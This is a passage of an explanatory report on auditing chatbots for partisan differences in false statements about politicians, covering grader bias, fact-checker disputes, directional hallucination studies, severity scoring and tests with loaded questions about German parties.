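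### How a grader can create a party gap

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's statements about each party's politicians are wrong, and a grader catches 90% of the errors about each party. The grader also wrongly flags 2% of the true statements about Party A and 6% of those about Party B.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Real errors caught | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% |
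| True statements wrongly flagged | 0.02 × 95% = 1.9% | 0.06 × 95% = 5.7% |
| Reported error rate | 6.4% | 10.2% |

The audit reports a gap of 3.8 percentage points that comes entirely from the grader's mistakes. The grader correctly judges 97.6% of the statements about Party A and 93.8% of those about Party B. Its overall accuracy is nearly 96%, which is higher than any agreement rate in HALoGEN.

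False flags distort the comparison more than missed errors do, because most statements are true. If 5% of the statements about each party were false, and the grader wrongly flagged 2% of the true ones but caught 90% of the errors about Party A and only 70% of those about Party B, the reported error rates would be 6.4% and 5.4%. The 20-point difference in catching errors would create a one-point gap, whereas a four-point difference in false flags would create a gap of nearly four points.

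A larger audit doesn't help, because more statements only make the false gap look more certain. With 2,200 independent statements per party, the false gap of 3.8 points would already easily pass a test of statistical significance. A grader can also hide a real gap. If the true error rates are 5% for Party A and 9% for Party B, but the grader now wrongly flags 6% of true statements about Party A and 2% about Party B, the reported rates are 10.2% and 9.9%.

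To detect this, the auditor needs a sample of statements about each party that careful people have checked independently of the grader. Telling a false-flag rate of 2% from one of 6%, with the usual 80% power, takes about 370 true statements per party. The auditor can then correct the results with this formula:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (share of errors caught − false-flag rate)

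For Party B in the table, this gives (10.2 − 6) / (90 − 6), or 5%. Both the checked sample and the audit add uncertainty to the corrected figure, so a small sample may not be enough to tell whether the parties' error rates differ.

### Party labels and AI graders

AI graders are cheap enough to check every statement in a large audit, but they are unreliable without a reference source. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked seven commercial models to judge claims that PolitiFact had already rated. When given only the claim, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68–70% of true claims as false. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with an average accuracy of 79% across true and false claims.

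Asking a model to supply its own sources may not solve the problem. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) told three small models from 2024 to support or rebut political claims with headlines from ten named news outlets. A news search found no similar headline for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku also cited left-leaning outlets from the list far more than right-leaning ones. Newer models with web search may do better, but giving the grader the relevant passage removes the need to trust its choice of sources.

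The examples in a grader's instructions can also push its errors in one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge received a few worked examples before grading answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples showed an answer being accepted, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20–30 points above the human consensus. An equal tilt towards rejected answers had no such effect. An auditor who wrote separate examples for each party could create a gap between the parties' measured error rates without noticing.

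#### Early experiments

Several experiments have tested whether a party label alone changes a model's verdict. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to classify 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. They showed each statement without a label and with each of four party names. Naming the far-right FPÖ made the models 17.2 percentage points more likely to call the same statement negative, and naming the Greens made them 13.9 points more likely to call it positive. The models' answers also shifted for the centre-left and centre-right parties, whereas human coders in an earlier version of the experiment reacted only to the FPÖ and the Greens. Because the task was to judge attitude rather than truth, the results show that labels can sway how a model reads a text but do not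 show that they cause factual misjudgements.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, a study of political stereotypes, did test judgements of truth. They gave four models, all now several generations old, 3,547 statements by Democrats and Republicans that PolitiFact had rated true or false. The models judged each statement with and without the speaker's party. Their accuracy was:

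| Model | Democrats, no label | Democrats, party label | Republicans, no label | Republicans, party label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5% | 60.9% | 65.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemini | 60.3% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.2% | 73.9% | 60.2% | 57.1% |

Once the prompt included a party, Llama 2 answered for only 1.59% of the Democrats' statements, or about 23 of them, so its large jump is weak evidence that a party label can change a grader's accuracy. GPT-3.5 provides better evidence because it answered for every statement. Its accuracy fell by seven points for Republicans and by less than two for Democrats.

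Differences between the parties are harder to interpret when the statements carry no party labels. PolitiFact had rated 62% of the Republican statements in the sample false, compared with 44% of the Democratic ones. A model that called everything false would therefore be 62% accurate on the Republican statements and 44% accurate on the Democratic ones, even though it treated both parties identically. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a general tendency to call statements false from partisan bias. An audit of a grader should report separately how often the grader flags true statements as false and how often it misses false ones.

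#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AlDahoul and Zaki attached invented social media profiles to 552 politically neutral claims, some with the words "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". They compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training moved Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B towards doubting posts with the Republican label more, and moved OLMo-2 32B the other way. When a model is close to undecided, these shifts amount to roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points. An auditor therefore can't assume that all AI graders lean the same way and has to test the particular model in use. Their tests of commercial models varied the poster's job, not party, so they don't show how those models respond to party labels.

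Their controls would be useful in any such test. They varied details irrelevant to truth, such as star signs and favourite colours, and found that training could change a model's reaction to a colour by as much as its reaction to a job. A small effect of a party label therefore means little unless it is larger than the effects of these irrelevant details. They also checked that each model treated posters with a record of false posts as less reliable, since a model that ignored the profile would appear unbiased.

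A grader's refusals can also be uneven. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 refused to write passages supporting a claim, including claims about Trump, far more often than passages criticising one. But when an automated fact-checker used the passages to find evidence, the distribution of its final verdicts shifted by at most about 4%.

Auditors can also hide the party from the grader. A program finds the passage in the reference source relevant to a statement, then replaces the politician's name and party with neutral labels in both the passage and the statement. The grader decides only whether the passage supports the statement. This won't work perfectly for famous politicians, whom a model may recognise from other details. Running a sample of statements with the party labels swapped would show how much the labels still affect the grades.

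### The dispute over fact-checkers

Jeoung and colleagues, like AlDahoul and Zaki, treat PolitiFact's ratings as the truth. Critics have long accused fact-checkers of making political judgements. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact and rate predictions before the events have happened. They argued that, in doing so, fact-checkers assume facts are never open to genuine political debate.

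They also criticised how fact-checkers select statements. If fact-checkers look mainly at claims they find doubtful, the share they rate false for each party depends partly on whose claims they doubt. Different organisations also choose very different statements. The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* describes a comparison by Chloe Lim of 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the *Washington Post*, in which only 77 statements appeared in both sets.

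Michelle Amazeen defended fact-checking in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argued that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples partly from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selection problem they complained about. She also pointed to agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that a shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well.

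A chatbot audit can avoid some of these problems. Graders check every atomic fact in the answers to a fixed set of questions, so nobody picks out only the suspicious claims, and they can set aside predictions and disputed causes as contested. Uscinski's point about agreement still applies, because graders with similar politics could agree with one another and all be wrong in the same direction.

#### Politically balanced panels

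One way to answer the charge of shared bias is to have people from both parties do the rating. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues used this approach to study Twitter suspensions in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). They sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, 2024).

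The researchers then compared what the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced panels of ordinary people rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It had still shared far more such links when the ratings came only from Republicans, which a liberal bias among the raters can't easily explain.

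A neutral rule can therefore produce unequal suspensions. Suppose a platform suspends 40% of the accounts that often share low-quality news and 2% of all others, without considering politics. If 10% of one group and 40% of another often share such news, the platform will suspend 5.8% of the first group and 17.2% of the second. A researcher looking for bias in the rule has to compare accounts from both groups that behaved alike.

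Mosleh and colleagues show that the difference in suspensions is not enough to establish bias by Twitter, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. The panels also rated whole news sites, which is easier than judging a single disputed sentence, and politically active Twitter users don't represent all Americans.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern for individual posts. They used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that labels a post as misleading only when users with differing views agree. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, even though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users.

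The same reasoning applies to AI graders. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. The difference could come from the posts, the chatbots or both. On a sample of 100 posts, the chatbots agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% and 57.7% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. When the people who supply the correct answers disagree this often, an auditor can't use their verdicts to tell whether a small gap between the parties comes from the grader. An auditor can learn more by giving the grader statements that official records confirm and changing only the party label.

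## False statements in open answers: how often and in which direction

No published study appears to compare how often chatbots released in 2025 or 2026 make false statements about named politicians from different parties. Researchers have counted errors about politicians without reporting the errors separately for each party, or compared parties without checking whether the statements about each were true.

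A *Washington Post* audit of voter guides shows how common errors about candidates can be. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the newspaper asked six chatbots which races and candidates would be on the ballot at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 replies. In 48% of them, the chatbot didn't say which congressional district the address was in. In 22% of the rest, it named the wrong district, so about 11% of all the guides pointed a voter to the wrong House race. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often only because they usually gave no district.

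Some of the errors were about particular politicians. Claude named Curt Meier, a Republican, and Ana Cordova, a Democrat, as Wyoming's candidates for the US Senate, when both were running for state office. Google AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed Steny Hoyer, a Democrat who announced his retirement in January, as running against an unnamed Republican. The *Post* compared chatbots rather than parties, but an auditor could sort errors like these by the candidate's party.

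Peters and colleagues cite evaluations in which chatbots' answers departed from parties' official positions 25–54% of the time and did worse for some parties than for others. These figures can't be used as error rates for statements about politicians, because a chatbot could misstate a party's tax policy and still describe its politicians' careers correctly.

### What GPT-4.1 records about each party

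The largest comparison of politicians by party is the count that Ghosh and colleagues made of favourable and unfavourable facts in GPTKB v1.5, the database of statements from GPT-4.1. Each statement has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a senator, "award" and the name of a prize. The researchers sorted the facts with a dictionary of positive and negative relations, and they made the same count for German politicians. The numbers of statements per politician were:

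| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| United States, positive | 0.359 (Democrats) | 0.361 (Republicans) |
| United States, negative | 0.0042 (Democrats) | 0.0056 (Republicans) |
| Germany, positive | 0.348 (left bloc) | 0.330 (right bloc) |
| Germany, negative | almost none | almost none |

Ghosh and colleagues found no strong evidence of a consistent bias to the left or right. The gap in negative statements between the American parties is weak evidence of one. There were so few negative statements that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, even if GPT-4.1 recorded negative facts at the same rate for both parties.

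The audit counted the facts recorded for each party but did not measure their accuracy by party. The two parties could have the same rate of recorded awards even if all the Democrats' awards were real and a third of the Republicans' were invented. A difference in recorded convictions could also be accurate, since one party's politicians may really have more of them. The dictionary probably misses many unfavourable facts, because "notableFor", one of the database's most common relations, can introduce a scandal as easily as an achievement.

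Ghosh and colleagues checked accuracy on a separate sample, which they sorted by subject. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each sampled statement with snippets from five web pages and rated it true, plausible or false. It rated 27.3% of the statements about politics false, the highest share among seven subjects, compared with 19.3% of those about people. It rated 75% of all the statements true, and this share did not clearly decline for more obscure subjects.

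The politics figure may be based on very few statements. The judge rated 72.7% of them true, 27.3% false and none plausible, which matches 8 true and 3 false statements out of 11. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 11 statements, the real error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 61%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the judge rated no statements "plausible" because political discourse is polarised. A small sample would be a simpler explanation. The judge rated about 7% of statements on most other subjects plausible, and at that rate a sample of 11 would contain none nearly half the time.

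A party comparison would need separate samples of statements about Democrats and Republicans, checked against the same kind of source. The database cost more than $14,000 to build, but it already exists. Distinguishing an error rate of 27% from one of 32% would take about 1,300 independent statements per party. An automated judge could check that many cheaply, but the auditor would also have to test the judge for the party-specific mistakes described in the previous section.

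The researchers also checked random statements from GPT-4.1 by hand until they had 50 that they couldn't verify as correct. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. For example, GPT-4.1 named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley represented Ohio in the House, but for another district, and he died in 1901.

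### Which way unsupported sentences lean

Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, studied the direction of errors instead of their number. They used 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which experts had labelled left, centre or right. Their method had four steps:

1. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article's main point.
2. Four models, including Llama 3 8B itself, answered the question using only the article.
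3. An automated detector compared each sentence of the answer with the article and marked it as supported, unverifiable or contradictory. Wang and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinations.
4. A classifier labelled each hallucinated sentence left-leaning or right-leaning. This step left out articles from centre sources.

The results, in percentages of sentences, were:

| Model | Unsupported, left sources | Unsupported, centre sources | Unsupported, right sources | Unsupported sentences classed as left | Same, right sources only |
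|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 22.5 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.1 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 67.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 66.9 | 61.9 |

Three of the four models made unsupported statements one to two percentage points more often when the article came from a left-leaning source than when it came from a right-leaning one. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. The asymmetry in content was larger. Across the four models, the classifier labelled 67.5% of the unsupported sentences left-leaning, and 63.2% even when the article came from a right-leaning source. Wang and colleagues conclude that models insert left-leaning content when they depart from the article, whatever its slant.

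Three of the models, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, reveal their full word probabilities, so their uncertainty can be measured as entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more widely over possible next words. Entropy averaged 0.64 in unsupported sentences and 0.32 in supported ones, which fits the idea that models produce more unsupported claims when they are uncertain. Unsupported sentences with higher entropy were also more likely to lean left in DeepSeek and Llama, but not in Mistral, so uncertainty doesn't consistently explain the left lean.

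#### Whether 50% is the right comparison

Wang and colleagues tested the 67.5% against 50%, the share they would expect if the unsupported sentences had no overall slant. That comparison works only if the classifier would label half of a politically balanced set of sentences left-leaning. Their evidence for this is a test on 1,446 articles, half from left-leaning sources and half from right-leaning ones. The classifier labelled as left-leaning 77% of the articles from left-leaning sources and 30% of those from right-leaning sources, or 53.4% overall. Its F1 score, which combines how many of a class's items it finds with how often its labels are correct, was 0.74.

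If the classifier made the same errors on sentences as on articles, the finding would hold, because correcting for those errors with the formula from the previous section would raise the left share from 67.5% to about 80%. But the classifier was trained on each article's headline and opening, up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). A single sentence gives it far less information, and it has no "neutral" option, so it must label "The governor signed the bill on Tuesday" either left or right.

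The classifier's error rates on sentences could be quite different. If it labelled 80% of left-leaning sentences correctly but also labelled 55% of right-leaning ones left, it would report a left share of 67.5% for a set split evenly between the two. Classifier noise would pull the measured share towards 50%, and so make the finding conservative, only if the errors were roughly balanced between left and right. Wang and colleagues argue that noise would have this effect, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out unequal accuracy.

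Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the classifier labelled as left about 70% of the unsupported sentences from left-leaning articles and 63% of those from right-leaning articles, a gap of about seven points. For whole articles, the figures were 77% and 30%, a gap of 47 points. The gap may be smaller for unsupported sentences because the models ignore the article's slant when they invent things, as Wang and colleagues believe. But the classifier may instead be unable to detect slant in one sentence and label most short texts left by default.

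The supported sentences could distinguish between these explanations, because they come from the same models, answer the same questions and have a similar form, but take their content from the articles. Wang and colleagues' counts imply nearly 100,000 such sentences, but they did not publish the share labeled left-leaning. If the classifier also labels about 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles as left-leaning, the apparent drift comes from the classifier. If it labels only 40% of them that way, the unsupported sentences do lean further left than the articles. The comparison should hold topic constant, because unsupported sentences were most common on subjects such as presidential politics, immigration and gun control, where the classifier may behave differently.

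Llama 3 wrote all the questions, so its wording could also have slanted every model's answers in the same direction. Wang and colleagues reply that Llama should then show the strongest leftward drift, yet it shows the weakest. This doesn't rule out an effect from the wording, because the other three models answered the same questions. Having a second model rewrite a sample of the questions would be a more direct test.

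#### From news articles to politicians

Even if the leftward drift is real, it doesn't show that models make more errors about one party's politicians. Wang and colleagues grouped the results by news source, and a sentence from a left-leaning article may be about a member of either party. The label "left-leaning" is also based on what a sentence resembles, regardless of whom it harms. An invented complaint that a Democratic president had abandoned the unions might count as left-leaning even though it damages a Democrat.

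An unsupported sentence may still be true. A model that adds a correct fact from memory has broken the instruction to use only the article, but it hasn't misinformed anyone. The detector will also have flagged some supported sentences by mistake. It was about 90% accurate in earlier tests, which did not focus on political news. Its flag rate for GPT-4o mini's answers was 7.8%, so it must have wrongly flagged less than 10% of the supported sentences there, but mistaken flags could still make up a large part of the 7.8%.

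All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and three of them are small. They may guess where a current chatbot would answer correctly or state that the article doesn't contain the answer. The study is mainly useful for a party audit because it distinguishes how often a model errs from which way the errors point. A model could make equally many mistakes about two parties, and those mistakes could still favour one of them.

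### Chatbots instructed to persuade

The best-known evidence of a left-right gap in accuracy comes from experiments in which chatbots campaigned for a candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers told the models to stick to facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But across countries and models, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model in particular "made way more inaccurate claims".

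This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, since the extra false claims favoured the right. The two findings are compatible because researchers told the models which side to argue for in the persuasion experiments but not in the news study. Neither study counts errors about each party's politicians. A chatbot campaigning for Trump may make false claims that flatter Trump or harm Harris, and a party audit would count the first kind as errors about a Republican and the second as errors about a Democrat.

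Wang and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes when arguing for the right because they have to work against a left-leaning tendency. A chatbot may instead be repeating arguments by each candidate's supporters from its training data. If one side's arguments contained more false claims, the chatbot would repeat more of them even if it had no political leaning of its own. Mosleh and colleagues found that Twitter users who posted pro-Trump hashtags shared more links to low-quality news sites, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

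The grading could also contribute to the gap. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), an AI model did the fact-checking, and the researchers validated it against professional fact-checkers. Even if the model agreed well with them overall, it could still have wrongly marked more statements as false for one side.

The error rate also depends on the cutoff between accurate and inaccurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), another persuasion study, graders scored 12,681 claims about political issues for truthfulness on a scale that ran up to 100. Counting every claim with a score of 50 or below as inaccurate gives 545 errors, a rate of 4.3%. But 284 of those claims scored exactly 50, so counting only scores below 50 would cut the rate to 2.1%. If claims about one party's politicians score exactly 50 more often than claims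 about the other's, the choice of cutoff could create or remove a gap between the parties.

### Scoring the direction of an error

To find out whether errors favour one party's politicians, a grader can compare each false statement with the truth and record whether it makes the politician look better or worse. The statement alone isn't enough. Saying that a senator paid a fine for filing a form late sounds unfavourable, but it flatters a senator who was really convicted of fraud. These examples concern an imaginary senator:

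| False statement | Truth | Effect on the senator | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was born in 1961 | Was born in 1962 | None | Minor |
| Chaired the budget committee | Was an ordinary member | Flatters | Minor |
| Won a medal for bravery | Served without a medal | Flatters | Serious |
| Voted to restrict abortion | Voted against the restriction | Depends on the reader | Serious |
| Paid a fine for late filing | Was convicted of fraud | Flatters | Grave |
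| Was convicted of fraud | Was never charged | Harms | Grave |

The invented abortion vote needs its own label because some voters would admire it and others would condemn it, so a grader who marks it as harmful is applying their own politics. The auditor can record which political side the false position belongs to and leave the statement out of the counts of flattering and harmful errors. Graders from both parties can rate the other statements without seeing the politician's name or party.

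Auditors should report harmful and flattering errors separately. If they subtracted one count from the other, a model that made up 20 crimes and 20 medals would score zero, the same as a model that made up nothing.

A neutral model's errors could be mostly flattering for both parties. Published biographies contain far more achievements than disgraces, and GPTKB records roughly 75 positive statements about American politicians for every negative one. A model that confuses two politicians will therefore usually attribute a favourable or neutral fact to the wrong one. The relevant comparison is between the two parties' shares of flattering errors on the same kinds of question, not between either share and 50%.

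### Scoring severity

Severity levels let an auditor keep an invented fraud conviction apart from a slightly wrong birth year. One way to define the levels is by what would follow if someone believed the statement. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for election procedures, where they counted an answer as incomplete if following it could lead to a failure such as a rejected ballot. A similar scale for politicians could have three levels:

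- A minor error would not change a reasonable reader's opinion of the politician, such as a slightly wrong birth year or the wrong name for a committee.
- A serious error misrepresents the politician's record, qualifications or position on an important issue.
- A grave error invents or conceals a crime, corruption or abuse, or tells voters that a candidate has died or withdrawn.

The sexual misconduct allegation that Google's Gemma model invented about Senator Marsha Blackburn would be grave on this scale. Invented policies belong at least in the middle level. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that AI-made falsehoods misrepresented Keir Starmer more often than any other politician. Many of the fakes showed him announcing unpopular measures, such as toilet fees or a tax on Christmas decorations. People made those fakes deliberately, and the researchers could not measure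 their effect on opinion. But a chatbot that attributed such a policy to a politician by mistake would give voters the same false impression.

The type of fact doesn't reliably show how serious an error is. Wrong dates are usually minor errors in a biography, but a wrong date can also keep someone from voting. When Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had experts test five models for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, four generated the false claim that Nevadans couldn't register in the weeks before Election Day, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading and could keep voters from polls*. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019. A wrong date could also place a donation before a politician's vote instead of after it, which could suggest a bribe.

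The auditor can publish the number of errors at each level or combine them into one score by giving each level a weight. In this invented example, both parties have the same error rate of 5%:

| Per 1,000 statements | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 44 | 36 |
| Serious errors | 5 | 8 |
| Grave errors | 1 | 6 |
| All errors | 50 | 50 |
| Score with weights of 1, 5 and 25 | 94 | 226 |
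| Score with weights of 1, 2 and 4 | 58 | 76 |

Party B's score is 2.4 times Party A's with the steeper weights, but only 1.3 times with the flatter ones. No experiment can show how many wrong birth years are as serious as one invented conviction, so the auditor should set the weights before collecting answers and publish the underlying counts so that readers who disagree can apply their own weights.

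A chatbot that makes up a bribery case may also make up a date, a court and an accomplice. Each of these false atomic facts counts toward the ordinary error rate. When measuring severity, it makes more sense to count the invented case once, because otherwise one detailed fabrication will look like accusations of several crimes.

Reporting results separately for each type of fact also helps, because some types are much harder for models. When Zhu and colleagues had models extract facts about officials from Wikipedia pages, the F1 score was 88.6% for basic details such as birth dates and education, but only 56.5% for relatives. If a chatbot writes more about family in one party's biographies, it may make more errors in those biographies, most of them minor. It is also useful to record separately how convincing each answer looks. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing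 ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

Grave errors are rare enough that chance can easily produce a gap between parties. The example above has seven, one about Party A and six about Party B. If the model were equally likely to make a grave error about either party, seven errors would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight. Detecting a real difference between 0.1% and 0.6% takes about 2,200 independent statements per party, and more when many of them concern the same politician. Open biographies are an inefficient way to find grave errors, since most of their statements are about dates and jobs. Direct questions about investigations are more efficient, but the auditor should report their results separately, because such a question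 may prompt the model to invent a claim it would not make in an open answer.

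## Whether models accept false claims about one side more readily

A user who has read a false report that a senator faced fraud charges may ask a chatbot whether it is true, or may assume it is and ask how the case ended. An auditor can test a model with similar false claims about both parties and count how often it accepts them. The result depends heavily on which claims the auditor picks.

### Putting a false claim to a model

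Suppose Senator Smith has never faced criminal charges. An auditor can test a false accusation of fraud in three ways:

- A direct question asks whether the claim is true: "Has Senator Smith ever been charged with fraud?"
- A false-premise question takes the claim for granted: "Why did prosecutors drop the fraud charges against Senator Smith?"
- A paired choice offers two sentences that differ only in the name, such as "Senator Smith committed fraud" and "Senator Jones committed fraud", and asks which is more plausible.

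With the first two formats, a model accepts the claim if it repeats it as true or answers as though it were. For example, a model that replies "The evidence was too weak" has accepted that there were charges. The model corrects the claim if it says there were no charges or gives facts that rule them out. Any other response, such as general remarks about fraud cases or a refusal, is an evasion. A paired choice shows only which name the model picks.

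Some critics say that leading questions are designed to provoke errors. NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots on false claims, replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that its leading prompts reflect real use. That is a good reason to include leading questions, but an auditor still has to report their results separately from those of neutral questions.

Current chatbots correct most well-known election falsehoods. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 50 leading questions. The models refuted the false claim in the question in 91% of their English responses and affirmed it in about 1%. Nearly all the claims were about voter fraud, noncitizen voting or insecure voting systems. These claims are more common on the right, so the study can't show whether the models would refute the left's falsehoods as often.

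### The German study of loaded questions

The most detailed comparison of parties is *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, by three linguists at Bielefeld University. They took party positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice tool that recorded where each party stood on 38 policy claims before the 2024 European election. They then wrote questions that assumed the opposite of each position, such as whether voters regretted that the Social Democrats (SPD) opposed a policy the party in fact supported. They used six verbs, such as "regret", with each of 147 party positions, which gave 882 loaded questions. GPT-4o and two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each answered every question three times, and seven people labelled the answers.

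GPT-4o accepted the false claim in 41.4% of its answers, corrected it in 38.1% and answered imprecisely in the rest. The annotators counted "I don't know" as a correction, so the 38.1% slightly overstates how often the model corrected the claim.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o directly about each position, three times in a true version and three times in a false one. Its knowledge was firm if all six answers were right and weak if only two or three were. They then scored each loaded question from 0 to 6, with two points for every correction and one for every imprecise answer. The last three columns of this table follow from the study's published distribution of scores:

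| Party | Accepted | Imprecise | Corrected | Questions with firm knowledge | Average score, firm knowledge | Average score, weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 22.5% | 17.0% | 60.5% | 69% | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Die Linke (left) | 40.9% | 19.2% | 39.9% | 49% | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| CDU/CSU (centre right) | 50.9% | 23.0% | 26.1% | 26% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| SPD (centre left) | 51.1% | 23.0% | 26.0% | 31% | 4.2 | 1.4 |

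GPT-4o corrected false claims about the AfD more than twice as often as those about the two centrist parties, partly because its knowledge of the AfD's positions was better. Differences in knowledge account for roughly 40–60% of the gap in average score between the AfD and the CDU/CSU, depending on which party's mix of firm and weak knowledge the calculation uses.

Knowledge can't explain the last column, where GPT-4o challenged claims about the AfD much more often even though it didn't reliably know the party's position. But the published percentages imply that this comparison includes only 24 weak-knowledge questions about the AfD, covering four policy positions.

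The researchers left open whether the result reflects the left-leaning bias that other studies have reported, or whether the model may have picked up a human habit of challenging statements on controversial subjects. The second explanation would fit the finding that GPT-4o also corrected claims about Die Linke more often than claims about the centrist parties, since people argue more about Die Linke and the AfD than about the centre. The pattern also differed between models, with Llama correcting claims about Die Linke most often (28.6%, against 24.1% for the AfD).

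Plausibility is another possible cause. The AfD's positions are unusual and well known, so a model may reject a question that reverses one of them even if it can't recall the details. In a companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, the same group (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested plausibility with 1,104 questions that falsely placed a party leader at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o corrected 94% of the claims when the leader was doing something odd, such as performing a magic show, but only 74% when the leader was doing something normal, such as giving a speech.

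The pairing of parties mattered about as much. GPT-4o corrected 91–92% of the claims that paired the AfD with another party, 83% of those that paired the SPD with the CDU, and 70% of those that paired Die Linke with the SPD. A leader of Die Linke is more likely to speak to the SPD than an AfD leader is to speak to Die Linke. Sieker and colleagues published combined figures for both directions of each pairing, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o corrected false claims about one party's politicians more often than about the other's.

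### Why a test needs true claims too

A model could correct every false claim about a party simply by denying everything anyone says about it. To detect this, the auditor has to mix in true claims with the same form and subject. Here is an invented result:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the model rejected | 80% | 95% |
| True claims the model rejected | 5% | 20% |
| Correct responses, with equal numbers of true and false claims | 87.5% | 87.5% |

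The model is equally good at telling true claims from false ones for both parties, but it is 15 points more likely to say "no" to claims about Party B. If the audit used only the false claims, it would look as if the model protects Party B better against misinformation. If most of the claims were accusations, the model would also deny real misconduct by Party B's politicians more often.

The Bielefeld researchers collected answers to loaded questions with true premises but did not analyse them, so their study can't separate good judgement about the AfD from a general tendency to contradict. On their direct questions, GPT-4o tended to agree. It was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". If an audit had more questions with the correct answer "yes" for one party than for the other, it would find an accuracy gap caused only by this tendency.

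### Choosing between two names

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus, on American and Indian politics. They asked the models to choose which of two sentences was "more logically plausible". The 440 prompts in NeutQA-440 use ordinary descriptions, such as "administrative prowess" and "policy blunders", while the 440 in AdverQA-440 use extreme ones, such as eradicating poverty within one term or rigging a national election. The researchers ran each prompt three times and varied the order of the names.

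The American results strongly favoured the Democrats. With party names, the models linked favourable descriptions to the Democrats 600 times and to the Republicans 48 times. They linked unfavourable descriptions to the Republicans 580 times and to the Democrats 43 times. The pattern was similar for individual leaders. The share of favourable associations was 93.0% for Joe Biden, Barack Obama and John F. Kennedy, and 6.2% for Donald Trump, George W. Bush and Richard Nixon.

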